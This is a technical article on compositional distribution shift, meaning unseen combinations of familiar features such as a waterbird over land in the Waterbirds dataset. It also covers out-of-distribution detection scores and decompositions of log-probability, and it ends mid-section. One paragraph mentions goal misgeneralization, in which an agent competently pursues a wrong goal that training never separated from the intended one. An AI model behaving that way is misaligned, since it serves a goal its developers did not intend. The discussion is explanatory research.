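# Detecting unfamiliar combinations of familiar features as a kind of distribution shift

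## Distribution shift and the detectors meant to catch it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data people later use it on. Take a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training photographs show waterbirds over water, landbirds over land and a few landbirds over water. Someone then gives it a photograph of a gull in a forest. The training photographs include gulls and many forests, but none shows a waterbird over land.

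*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear over the matching background. The other 5% include 56 images of waterbirds over land. In one experiment, *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) removed those 56 images, so the training set had no waterbirds over land, and left the test images unchanged.

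When the training data included all four combinations, the plain classifier that Mahajan and colleagues used as a baseline got 62.3% right on whichever combination it handled worst. Without the waterbirds over land, it got 38.3%, which is worse than random guessing between the two labels. The classifier probably relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label depends on. With those 56 images removed, every training image with a land background is labeled "landbird".

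### Features and their distributions

A feature, which many papers call an "attribute", is a property of an input that takes one of several values. In Waterbirds, the two features are the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). Papers on neural networks also use "feature" for the numbers inside a network, but "internal representation" is a less confusing term for those. Except for the middle column, which follows from the deletion, the counts below come from *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations.

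| Combination | Training images, original | Training images after the deletion | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 4,739 | 5,794 |

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. The training distribution produced the training images, and the test distribution produces the images the model is given afterwards. Each has one marginal distribution per feature, which describes how often each value of that feature occurs regardless of the other features. In the middle column, 1,057 of 4,739 images (22%) show a waterbird, and 3,498 (74%) show land. The joint distribution describes how often each full combination of values occurs, and in these images a waterbird never appears over land. The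 marginals alone don't reveal this. If bird and background varied independently, we would expect about 780 images of waterbirds over land.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs, or combinations, with probability above zero. After the deletion, the training support has three combinations and the test support has four, although both values of each feature occur in training. Mahajan and colleagues call this kind of change, where new combinations appear but no new feature values do, compositional shift.

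The table shows that the test set also differs from the training set in a more ordinary way, since half of its backgrounds are land instead of 74%. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set would mix the effects of both changes, which is a reason to measure accuracy separately for each combination. A count of zero in the table also does not prove a probability of zero, because a combination may be too rare to have appeared in 4,739 draws. In this experiment the researchers removed the combination by hand, so its probability is known to be zero, but outside the laboratory it is usually unclear whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare.

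### From a score to a flag

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector picks out inputs unlike the training data so that a person or a more cautious routine can deal with them. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

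Most detectors compute a single score for each input and flag the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) still describes this as the dominant approach. To set the threshold, whoever sets up the detector scores a batch of normal inputs and chooses a value that lets a large share of them, typically 95%, pass. This requires no examples of outliers, which is convenient because one seldom knows in advance what they will look like. At the 95% setting, about one normal input in twenty raises a false alarm.

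Researchers compare detectors mainly by two metrics. To illustrate both, suppose a detector gives strangeness scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 to five normal images, and 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to five outliers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher strangeness score than a random normal input. The ten images form 25 pairs of one outlier and one normal image. The outlier has the higher score in 23 of them. The two exceptions pair the normal image that scored 7 with the outliers that scored 5 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure well below 50% means the detector ranks outliers as more normal than the normal inputs.

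FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as normal", the reverse of its usual sense in medical tests. With only five normal images, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 7. The outliers at 5 and 6 are then accepted too, because of a single odd-looking normal image, so the FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%.

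A high AUROC can accompany a high FPR95 on real data too. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested a simple confidence score on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using six other image collections as outliers. The average AUROC was 90.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest, in a footnote they call debatable, that 90% or above is "excellent". But the average FPR95 was 51.0%, meaning that the detector missed about half of the outliers at the usual threshold.

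### How detectors compute the score

The cheapest scores use what the classifier puts out anyway. For an input $x$ the classifier computes one number $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

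An input counts as unfamiliar if the classifier gives its predicted class a low probability. Taken at face value, this probability is a poor guide to how confident the classifier should be. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability was 91%. But correctly classified digits tended to get even higher probabilities, and the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

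The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In a task with two classes, logits of 4 and 1 give a maximum probability of 95%, and so do logits of 14 and 11. The energy score of Liu and colleagues, $\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$, also depends on the overall level of the logits, and is about 4 for the first pair and 14 for the second (the energy itself is the negative of this score). In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.2 and 7.1. Across the six outlier collections, switching to energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC by only one point.

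Other detectors measure distance in the model's internal representation, usually the list of numbers $h(x)$ in the last layer before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

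Here $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much the training images' representations vary around their class means in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to distance in directions where they vary little. Scores near zero indicate normal images, and large negative scores indicate strange ones. The bird classifier would have two means, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, and none for backgrounds. A waterbird over land can get a large negative score only if its representation contains some information about the mismatch and is far from both means.

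The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a trained network's representations and found that they did not. Their own score, which does not rely on this assumption, is the distance from the input's representation to that of the $k$-th closest training image, with $k$ set to 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing every input with stored training images can require a lot of computation for large datasets, though Sun and colleagues had already said that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images.

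Some detectors use both the model's output and its representation. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes ViM as combining a score from the logits with the size of the part of the representation that lies outside the main directions in which the training data vary.

One-class models learn what normal data look like without using class labels, which suits jobs such as monitoring a machine or spotting fraud. Deep SVDD, introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018), trains a network $\phi$ to map normal inputs into a small sphere, as close as possible to its fixed centre $c$. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert^2$. A network that maps every input to the centre would achieve a perfect training result but detect nothing. Ruff and colleagues show that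 certain design choices, such as including constant terms in the network's layers, make this collapse possible, and they avoid those choices.

The most direct approach is a density model, which estimates the probability distribution of the training data and treats inputs with a low estimated probability as outliers. Liu and colleagues call this a natural choice but cite earlier research in which the densities estimated by deep generative models proved unreliable for detecting outliers. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) note in *Expecting The Unexpected* that photographs have too many dimensions for pixel-by-pixel modelling to be generally feasible. They instead fit a density to quantities computed by a network, namely the scores of other detectors. Density models overlap with distance methods, since the Mahalanobis score corresponds to the log-density of the nearest Gaussian.

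*MM++* (2026), which proposes a new variant of the Mahalanobis method, still uses maximum softmax probability, energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores as baselines.

### The waterbird over land as a problem for detectors

Guille-Escuret and colleagues criticise the field for testing these scores almost exclusively on new classes, meaning pictures of things for which the classifier has no label. Their benchmark includes five kinds of shift. One consists of pictures that show objects of two known classes at once, which resembles the waterbird over land. They give the example of a system that searches images for dangerous objects and passes a picture of a knife and a hat as safe because it recognises the hat.

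An image of a knife beside a hat has no single correct label, so flagging it is clearly right. A gull in a forest does have a correct label, and the classifier can give it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues observe that when correct classification is possible, people often prefer a model that copes with the shift to a detector that flags it. The value of detection therefore depends on what the model would have answered and why. A flag on the gull wastes somebody's time if the classifier relies on the bird, but it may be the only protection against a confident mistake if the classifier relies on the background.

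The first question is whether inputs like this one form a separate kind of distribution shift, with a sound definition and a way to measure it, or are just ordinary rare inputs. The second is whether detectors miss them. They might, because scores designed to detect unfamiliar objects may not change when familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar arrangement.

Agents, systems that choose actions instead of labels, can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, then competently pursue it in a new situation. This is called goal misgeneralization. A classifier that has learned "land" in place of "landbird" looks much like an agent that has learned the wrong one of two goals that training never separated. The remaining question is whether these are the same failure.

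## What counts as a new combination of known features

For a classifier trained without waterbirds over land, a gull in a forest is a new combination of known features, while a gull on a snowfield has a new feature, because no training image contains snow. Mahajan and colleagues formalize this distinction by describing each input $x$ with a list of feature values $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$, which for the birds has two entries, the kind of bird and the background. A training example comes from drawing a combination with probability $p(z)$ and then an image of that combination with probability $p(x\mid z)$. Test examples are drawn in the same two steps, with probabilities $q(z)$ and $q(x\mid z)$.

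Write $\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}$ for the combinations with non-zero probability in training and in testing. Write $\mathcal Z^{\times}$ for the Cartesian product of the values seen in training, which contains every combination one can assemble from those values, whether or not they ever occurred together. The change from $p$ to $q$ is a compositional shift if

$$p(x\mid z)=q(x\mid z)\ \text{ for all } z\in\mathcal Z^{\times}, \qquad \mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\not\subseteq\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\subseteq\mathcal Z^{\times}.$$

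The first condition is that features produce inputs in the same way in training and at test time. The bird images satisfy it because the same cut-and-paste procedure made both sets. It would fail if the test photographs came from an infrared camera, because even a duck on a lake would then look different. The condition also covers combinations that never occur in training, and no amount of training data can confirm it for those. For example, if real gulls in forests mostly sat half hidden among leaves, the training images would not show it.

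The second condition requires at least one combination in the test distribution to have zero probability in training. In the bird test set, one combination is new and the other three are familiar. The third condition requires every test combination to consist of feature values seen in training, which rules out the snowfield. It also rules out new classes, because the label is one of the features. For example, a photograph of a bat would have a new label value, and a classifier that can output only "waterbird" or "landbird" could not classify it correctly.

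The definition allows any change in the marginals. For example, the bird test set has a smaller share of land backgrounds than the training set, but the shift is still compositional.

The term comes from *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in which a model sees a scene before and after an action and has to name the action. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from it in which the model has to recognise a drawer being opened after seeing only doors opened and drawers closed. None of the benchmark's test combinations occurs in training, which is a stricter condition than Mahajan and colleagues require. Other papers use different names for nearly the same idea, such as "combinatorial distribution shift" in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) and "out-of-combination" in *Learning to Extrapolate*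 (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023).

### States and actions

A world model is a program that predicts how an environment changes when an agent takes a given action, so that the agent can try out plans before acting. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, carry the definition over to such models. The state of the environment is a list of physical factors, such as the position of a block and the position of the agent, and the action becomes one more entry in the list. Let $\mathcal C^{\text{tr}}$ be the set of state-action combinations that occur at any moment of any training run, $\mathcal C^{\text{te}}$ the same for the test runs, and $\mathcal Z_k^{\text{tr}}$ and $\mathcal A^{\text{tr}}$ the values of factor $k$ and the actions seen in training. Then

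$$\mathcal C^{\times}=\Bigl(\prod_{k}\mathcal Z_k^{\text{tr}}\Bigr)\times\mathcal A^{\text{tr}},\qquad \mathcal C^{\text{te}}\not\subseteq\mathcal C^{\text{tr}},\qquad \mathcal C^{\text{te}}\subseteq\mathcal C^{\times}.$$

A given action in a given state must have the same effect in training and in testing. This requirement replaces the one that $p(x\mid z)$ stay fixed.

Gaps of this kind arise easily because the training runs usually come from an expert pursuing a goal. In the Push-T task, the agent has to push a block to a target position, and the expert moves towards the block whenever it is far away. A model that ignores the supplied action and predicts "the agent gets closer to the block" therefore fits these moments well. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to navigate while keeping away from the block. Every position and every movement is familiar, but the model now has to predict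 what happens when an agent far from the block doesn't move towards it.

Positions and movements are continuous, so a count of zero means little, and the benchmark relaxes the definition to include combinations that the training data cover thinly, even if they are not strictly absent. Nam and colleagues check each group of factors separately, requiring among other things that at least 95% of the test values lie where the training data are not extremely sparse. They then estimate how densely the training data cover the full combinations. They also note that recombining familiar factors can produce camera images unlike any in training, so a model that works from images may interpret the scene incorrectly before it predicts anything.

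### Neighbouring kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, start from the same assumption that features produce inputs in a fixed way and only their frequencies change. They divide the changes into three kinds. A spurious correlation is a link between two features, often the label and something irrelevant, that holds in training but not in testing. In low-data drift, some value of a feature is much rarer in training than in testing. In unseen data shift, a value is missing from training altogether. For a label $y$ and one other feature $a$, they write

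$$p(y)=\sum_a p(y\mid a)\,p(a)$$

and observe that spurious correlation changes the first factor, while low-data drift and unseen data shift change the second.

This scheme has no separate name for missing combinations. If the training data has no waterbirds over land, $p(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{land})$ is zero in training, which is the limiting case of a spurious correlation. Wiles and colleagues list unseen data shift, the limiting case of low-data drift, separately because of its practical importance, but they don't do the same for spurious correlation. The original Waterbirds data, which has all four combinations with one of them rare, and the reduced data, which has only three, therefore both count as spurious correlation.

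Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, come closer with a category they call attribute generalization. It applies when an attribute value has zero probability in training given the label and $x_{\text{core}}$, the parts of the input that really indicate the label, so that $p_{\text{train}}(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$. Because the formula is conditional on the label, the category includes both new values, such as a background that never occurs in training, and new combinations, such as a background that occurs in training but never with this kind of bird.

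*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers a rival scheme with only two kinds of shift, both defined over features that do not determine the label. Values with non-zero probability in only one of training and testing contribute to diversity shift, while values that occur in both but go with different labels contribute to correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division. A waterbird over land falls under correlation shift, since land backgrounds occur in both training and testing. But suppose forests and fog both occur in training, while a foggy forest appears only in testing. Neither feature determines the label, so the pair counts as one unseen value, and this new combination of familiar features falls under diversity shift instead.

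Ye and colleagues measure correlation shift with a formula that, for a feature with separate values like the background, reads

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}\,\sum_y\bigl|p(y\mid a)-q(y\mid a)\bigr|.$$

We can compute this measure for the bird data using a test distribution with the same marginals as the training data but with bird and background independent. It is 0.32 for the original training set and 0.33 for the set without the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds. The measure barely changes, although the plain classifier did far worse on its worst combination when trained without those images.

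Still, the difference between 56 images and none can be treated as a matter of degree. *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) describes compositional shift as a severe form of subpopulation shift, the general term for changes in how common various groups are. On that view, compositional shift is at the end of a scale, and whether it deserves separate treatment depends on whether anything besides the count changes there.

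### Borderline cases

Several published set-ups are borderline cases. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, illustrate spurious correlation with a training set that has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Six of the nine combinations are missing, so this is a compositional shift by the definition above. In their experiments, however, they add 1% counterexamples. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, test models on new subpopulations of known classes. For example, a model may have to label a dog as "dog" when it has never seen that breed. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) pools the values seen in all positions of the list, so an object that has appeared in one position counts as known in all of them.

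| Case | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of 4,795 training images show waterbirds over land | Rare group | The probability is low but not zero |
| Shape and colour match in training except for 1% counterexamples (Jeon and colleagues) | Strong correlation | Whether the counterexamples include every pair |
| A state and an action that almost never coincide in training (Nam and colleagues) | New in AnyGoal, rare under the strict definition | Where one sets the density threshold |
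| An unseen breed inside a known class (Santurkar and colleagues) | New value if breed is a feature, possibly a new combination if the features are size, coat and ears | The feature vocabulary |
| An object seen only on the left appears on the right | New value of "object on the right", or a new combination if values are pooled | Whether positions share one list of values |
| A block that was always grey in training is green | New value, if colour is on the list at all | AnyGoal lists only factors that vary in training |
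| A knife and a hat together, each seen alone before | New combination if "has a knife" and "has a hat" are features | A one-label classifier still has no single correct answer |

Some of these cases depend on how rare a combination must be to count as new, and others depend on which features are on the list. More data can help only with the first kind.

### The argument for a separate kind

The argument for treating new combinations as a separate kind of shift rests on three premises, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The first is that the joint distribution of features can change while the marginal distribution of each feature stays the same. The second is that models and detectors respond differently to this change than to other shifts. The third is that different remedies work for it.

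If bird and background became independent in the reduced training set while both marginals stayed fixed, waterbirds over land would rise from 0% to 16.5% of the images, and landbirds over water from 3.9% to 20.3%. Any procedure that monitors each feature separately would miss this change, however much data it had.

The second premise is empirical. A clean test would keep the frequency of each value fixed and change only which values occur together. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) partly does this with tasks that chain several modules. It shifts the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring modules in eleven steps and measures the resulting difference between training and test pairs. Accuracy on new compositions falls as that difference grows, both for models that answer directly and for models that work step by step. But the difference also grows when single modules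 become more or less common, so the result supports the premise without separating the effect of new pairings from that of changed module frequencies.

In Causal Triplet, a standard image network named the action correctly in 96% of familiar test cases but only 36% of those with a new action-object pair. With entirely new objects, a similarly trained network's accuracy fell from 94% to 48%. These results don't establish that new combinations are harder than new values, because the two tests used different splits of the data and the results varied a lot between runs. In a follow-up analysis, Liu and colleagues froze the network trained on the familiar pairs and trained a second classifier to identify the object from the network's internal representation of the action. It succeeded 87% of the time, so the "action" representation contained a lot of information about the object. Using that information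 to name the action is a shortcut that fails on new pairs. A corresponding test for detectors would compare their scores on familiar combinations, new combinations and new values from the same dataset.

The third premise requires a remedy that works when a combination is rare and fails when it is missing, or the reverse. Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) is a natural candidate because it gives more weight in training to whichever combination the model currently handles worst, but it cannot do this for a combination with no training images. Mahajan and colleagues compared GroupDRO with plain training and with their own method, compositional risk minimization (CRM), which scores a combination by adding one term per feature and then corrects for the combinations absent from training. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in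 which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading feature. The figures give accuracy on the worst combination, averaged across experiments that each left a different combination out of training.

| Training method | Waterbirds, all present | Waterbirds, one missing | CelebA, all present | CelebA, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.3% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| GroupDRO | 87.3% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
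| CRM | 86.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 81.8% |

The Waterbirds results support the premise well, since GroupDRO adds 25 points when the combination is rare and nothing when it is missing. On CelebA, GroupDRO keeps much of its advantage even when a combination is missing. In the one case where the training data have no blond women, Gaudi and colleagues report 4.0% for plain training, 71.7% for GroupDRO and 73.3% for CRM. So a missing combination does not by itself make the usual remedies useless.

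Yang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 models, found a similar contrast. Rebalancing the data for the last stage of a classifier raised accuracy on the worst group by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations but lowered it by 0.4 points on datasets that need attribute generalization. Only three datasets are marked as needing attribute generalization, and one of them, Living17, comes from BREEDS, so the 0.4-point drop reflects new subpopulations as much as new combinations.

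Jeon and colleagues, however, tested 26 methods and concluded that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others. This counts against building a separate remedy for each heading in the scheme of Wiles and colleagues. It counts less against the third premise, because that premise is about a complete absence of counterexamples, and the 1% that were included relaxed that condition.

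### The objection that it is only covariate shift

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ differs between training and testing, but $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) lists it beside label shift, where $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same, and concept shift, where $p(x)$ stays the same. The gull in the forest looks like covariate shift, because a clear photograph of a gull shows a waterbird whatever the background.

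This is correct for clear photographs but not for ambiguous ones. If a dim shape in a forest could be a gull or a pigeon, the right probabilities depend on how common waterbirds are over land, which has changed. In Mahajan and colleagues' framework, all images are ambiguous to some degree, so the correct $p(z\mid x)$ differs between training and testing.

Even for clear photographs, "covariate shift" covers two very different situations. Netanyahu and colleagues distinguish shifts in which the ratio of test to training probability is bounded, for which rigorous guarantees exist, from "out-of-support" shifts, in which test inputs had zero probability in training. A common remedy for bounded shifts is to weight each training example by that ratio. In the original Waterbirds data, waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images, so each one gets a weight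 of about 9.5. After the deletion, weighting is impossible because the training set has no such images and the ratio would require dividing 11.1% by zero.

The same division appears in theory. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner choosing among finitely many yes-or-no rules can generalize to any test distribution if every possible input has some probability in training. If some inputs have none, there are cases in which every learner can fail, however many examples it gets. This is because two models can agree everywhere in the training distribution and differ outside it, so the training data give no reason to prefer either one. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) makes this point for causal models.

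Netanyahu and colleagues treat new combinations as a special case of out-of-support inputs, and concede that without further assumptions they may be just as hard as any other. The narrower category is still useful because training has covered every feature value in a new combination. In a table with the values of one feature as rows and the values of another as columns, a new combination is an empty cell whose row and column both have entries. A value absent from training, such as a snowfield, would be a column with no entries. One can fill in the cell for a new combination if the table has enough regularity of the right kind, and there are theorems on which cells that regularity determines.

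### The objection that almost every input is a new combination

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that machine learning models normally face novel inputs. They call a new input an interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point, and an extrapolation otherwise. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a training set needs roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ examples before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull, or about 11 trillion examples in 100 dimensions.

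Most test images still fall outside the hull of the training images when a network's internal representation is used instead of pixels. The paper tested this with 30 of the 512 numbers in the representation of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Only 1% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull, and for CIFAR none did. Since networks classify images outside the hull well, the paper concludes that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to accuracy.

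Balestriero and colleagues simulated data along a one-dimensional curve and found that the number of examples needed for a new one to fall inside their hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space that the curve winds through. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) later argued that images have many pixels but vary in far fewer ways, but this does not answer the point about hulls, because the simulated data varied in only one way.

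Lying outside the convex hull of the training data and being a new combination are different properties. A new photograph of a duck on a lake almost certainly lies outside the hull, yet it shows a common combination. A new combination can also lie inside the hull. Suppose objects come in sizes 1 to 3 and brightnesses 1 to 3, and training includes every pair except size 2 with brightness 2. The missing pair is a new combination in the middle of the hull.

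The objection applies again if the list of features is long. CelebA describes each face by 40 yes-or-no attributes, and Gaudi and colleagues note that covering every combination would take over a trillion images. The training set has 162,770 images, so it contains at most one in 6.7 million of the possible combinations. We therefore learn almost nothing about a face from knowing that it is a new combination of the 40 attributes. Most of the missing combinations are presumably rare, and a detector that flagged them all would flag a good share of ordinary faces.

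So the idea is useful only for small groups of features, which somebody has to choose. Nam and colleagues suggest one principle. If the next value of each physical factor depends on only a few of the others, a complete state-action combination can be new even though each of those small groups has occurred in training. For a model that has learned the separate mechanisms, the inputs to each one are then familiar. The bird example shows that this principle is not enough. The correct label depends only on the bird, and waterbirds are familiar, but a classifier that relies on the background still fails. The groups therefore have to include the features the model uses as well as those the correct label depends on.

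### The objection that the line depends on the feature vocabulary

Suppose we replace the features "kind of bird" and "background" with a single feature, "scene", that has four values, one of them "waterbird over land". The reduced training set then lacks one value of "scene", so the same photographs count as unseen data shift, even though the images and the classifier have not changed.

Conversely, a new value can be described as a new combination of familiar parts, and Netanyahu and colleagues use this as a method. They describe each input as a known training point plus a difference. For example, a model that has learned a function from inputs between 0 and 10 may have to handle 14, which can be written as 8 plus 6. The point 8 occurs in training, and so does a difference of 6, for instance between 9 and 3, but the two never occur together because their sum lies outside the training range.

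The definition does depend on the choice of features, since $\mathcal Z^{\times}$ has no meaning until someone has listed them, but some lists are better than others. With the single feature "scene", the three known values carry no information about the fourth. With two features, a learner can learn what land looks like from landbirds over land, and what waterbirds look like from waterbirds over water. Whether that helps is an empirical question. The method of Netanyahu and colleagues has a guarantee only if the function being learned can be written, in the new description, as a product of one part that depends on the known point and another that depends on the difference. If it can't, rewriting 14 as 8 plus 6 does not help.

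The first condition of the definition also limits the choice. Someone made the bird images by pasting a picture of a bird onto a background, and could have paired any bird with any background, so "kind of bird" and "background" correspond to separate steps in making the image. Real photographs seldom come with a record of such steps, and two careful researchers could list different features for the same collection. They would then disagree about which inputs are new combinations, though each could be right about their own list. The model may divide the images differently again. If a network has learned "bird with water around it" as one internal property, it does not have the two features that the researchers varied, and what they call a familiar bird in a familiar place may match nothing it has learned.

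## Measuring how unusual a combination is

Once the features are chosen, a detector needs a score for how unusual a combination of their values is. The combination's probability in the training data is the obvious choice, but it can be low either because one of the values is rare or because common values seldom occur together. Only the second makes the combination itself unusual. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High-Density Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) lists these as separate types of anomaly. An object may have a shape that no other object has, or it may have an ordinary shape and an ordinary colour that no other object has together. Foorthuis argues that odd combinations matter in practice because people who commit fraud keep their actions as close as possible to legitimate ones.

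### Splitting the log-probability

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the whole combination $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, and $p_i(x_i)$ the marginal probability of its value for feature $i$. If the features were independent, $p(x)$ would equal the product of the marginals. Multiplying and dividing by that product and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x)=\sum_i \log p_i(x_i)\;+\;\log\frac{p(x)}{\prod_i p_i(x_i)}.$$

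The sum depends only on how common each value is. The last part, called the dependence term or pointwise total correlation, is zero when the combination occurs exactly as often as independence predicts, positive when it occurs more often, and negative when it occurs less often. The following figures for the original Waterbirds training set use natural logarithms and are rounded.

| Combination | Sum over single values | Dependence term | $\log p(x)$ |
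|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | −0.56 | +0.25 | −0.32 |
| Landbird over water | −1.62 | −1.64 | −3.26 |
| Waterbird over water | −2.81 | +1.30 | −1.51 |
| Waterbird over land | −1.76 | −2.69 | −4.45 |

Scoring each feature value separately makes a duck on a lake the most unusual image, because waterbirds and water backgrounds are both in the minority. A waterbird over land stands out only because of its dependence term. Removing the 56 images of that combination reduces its probability to zero and the term to minus infinity.

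For continuous features, densities take the place of probabilities. Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, start from Sklar's theorem, which separates the marginals from the dependence. Replace each value $x_i$ with $F_i(x_i)$, the share of the distribution that lies below it. The joint density then equals the product of the marginal densities and a function $c$ of these shares, the copula density:

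$$f(x)=c\bigl(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\bigr)\prod_i f_i(x_i).$$

The dependence term is therefore $\log c$. Unlike the full log-density, it does not change if someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres, because the copula density depends only on each value's rank within its own feature.

The dependence term combines interactions between two features, three features and so on, but it can be split further. *Orthogonal decomposition of multivariate densities in Bayes spaces* (Genest, Hron and Nešlehová, 2022) divides a density into an independent part and an interaction part. It then extends the idea to many variables with a version of the Hoeffding–Sobol identity, which writes a function as a sum of one piece for each subset of its variables.

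### Two small examples

Take two features scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, such as height and arm span, and suppose that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho=0.9$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point from the mean is

$$M^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is $0.45/0.19\approx 2.4$ for the point (1.5, 1.5), a tall person with long arms, and $8.55/0.19=45$ for (1.5, −1.5), a tall person with short arms. In both cases, each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is not unusual, since about 13% of values lie at least that far out. The sum over single values is also the same for both points, but the dependence term is +1.9 for the first and −19.4 for the second. By this distance measure, about 31% of people would lie farther from the mean than the first point, but only about one in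 six billion would lie farther than the second.

The Mahalanobis distance works here because the correlation describes the whole relationship. It can fail completely when the relationship only appears across three or more features. Suppose three yes-or-no features take only the values with an even number of ones in training (000, 011, 101 and 110), each a quarter of the time. Any two features show 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so every pair looks independent. The combination 111 never occurs, but it has the same Mahalanobis distance as the four combinations that do.

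The covariance matrix of this training set has ¼ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every value differs from its mean by ½. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 3 for all eight possible combinations, including 111. The dependence term for the full triple, however, is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for the four seen combinations and minus infinity for the other four. The same construction works for any number of features $d$. Every group of $d-1$ features looks independent, so a procedure that examines only smaller groups cannot detect the rule.

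### Density models built from pairs

Pearson and colleagues estimate the copula density from data, using a construction that turns one function of $d$ variables into $d(d-1)/2$ functions of two variables, called pair-copulas. Twenty variables need 190 of them. They arrange the variables in a line with strongly dependent ones next to each other, and with three variables the density becomes

$$f(x)=f_1f_2f_3\cdot c_{12}\cdot c_{23}\cdot c_{13|2}.$$

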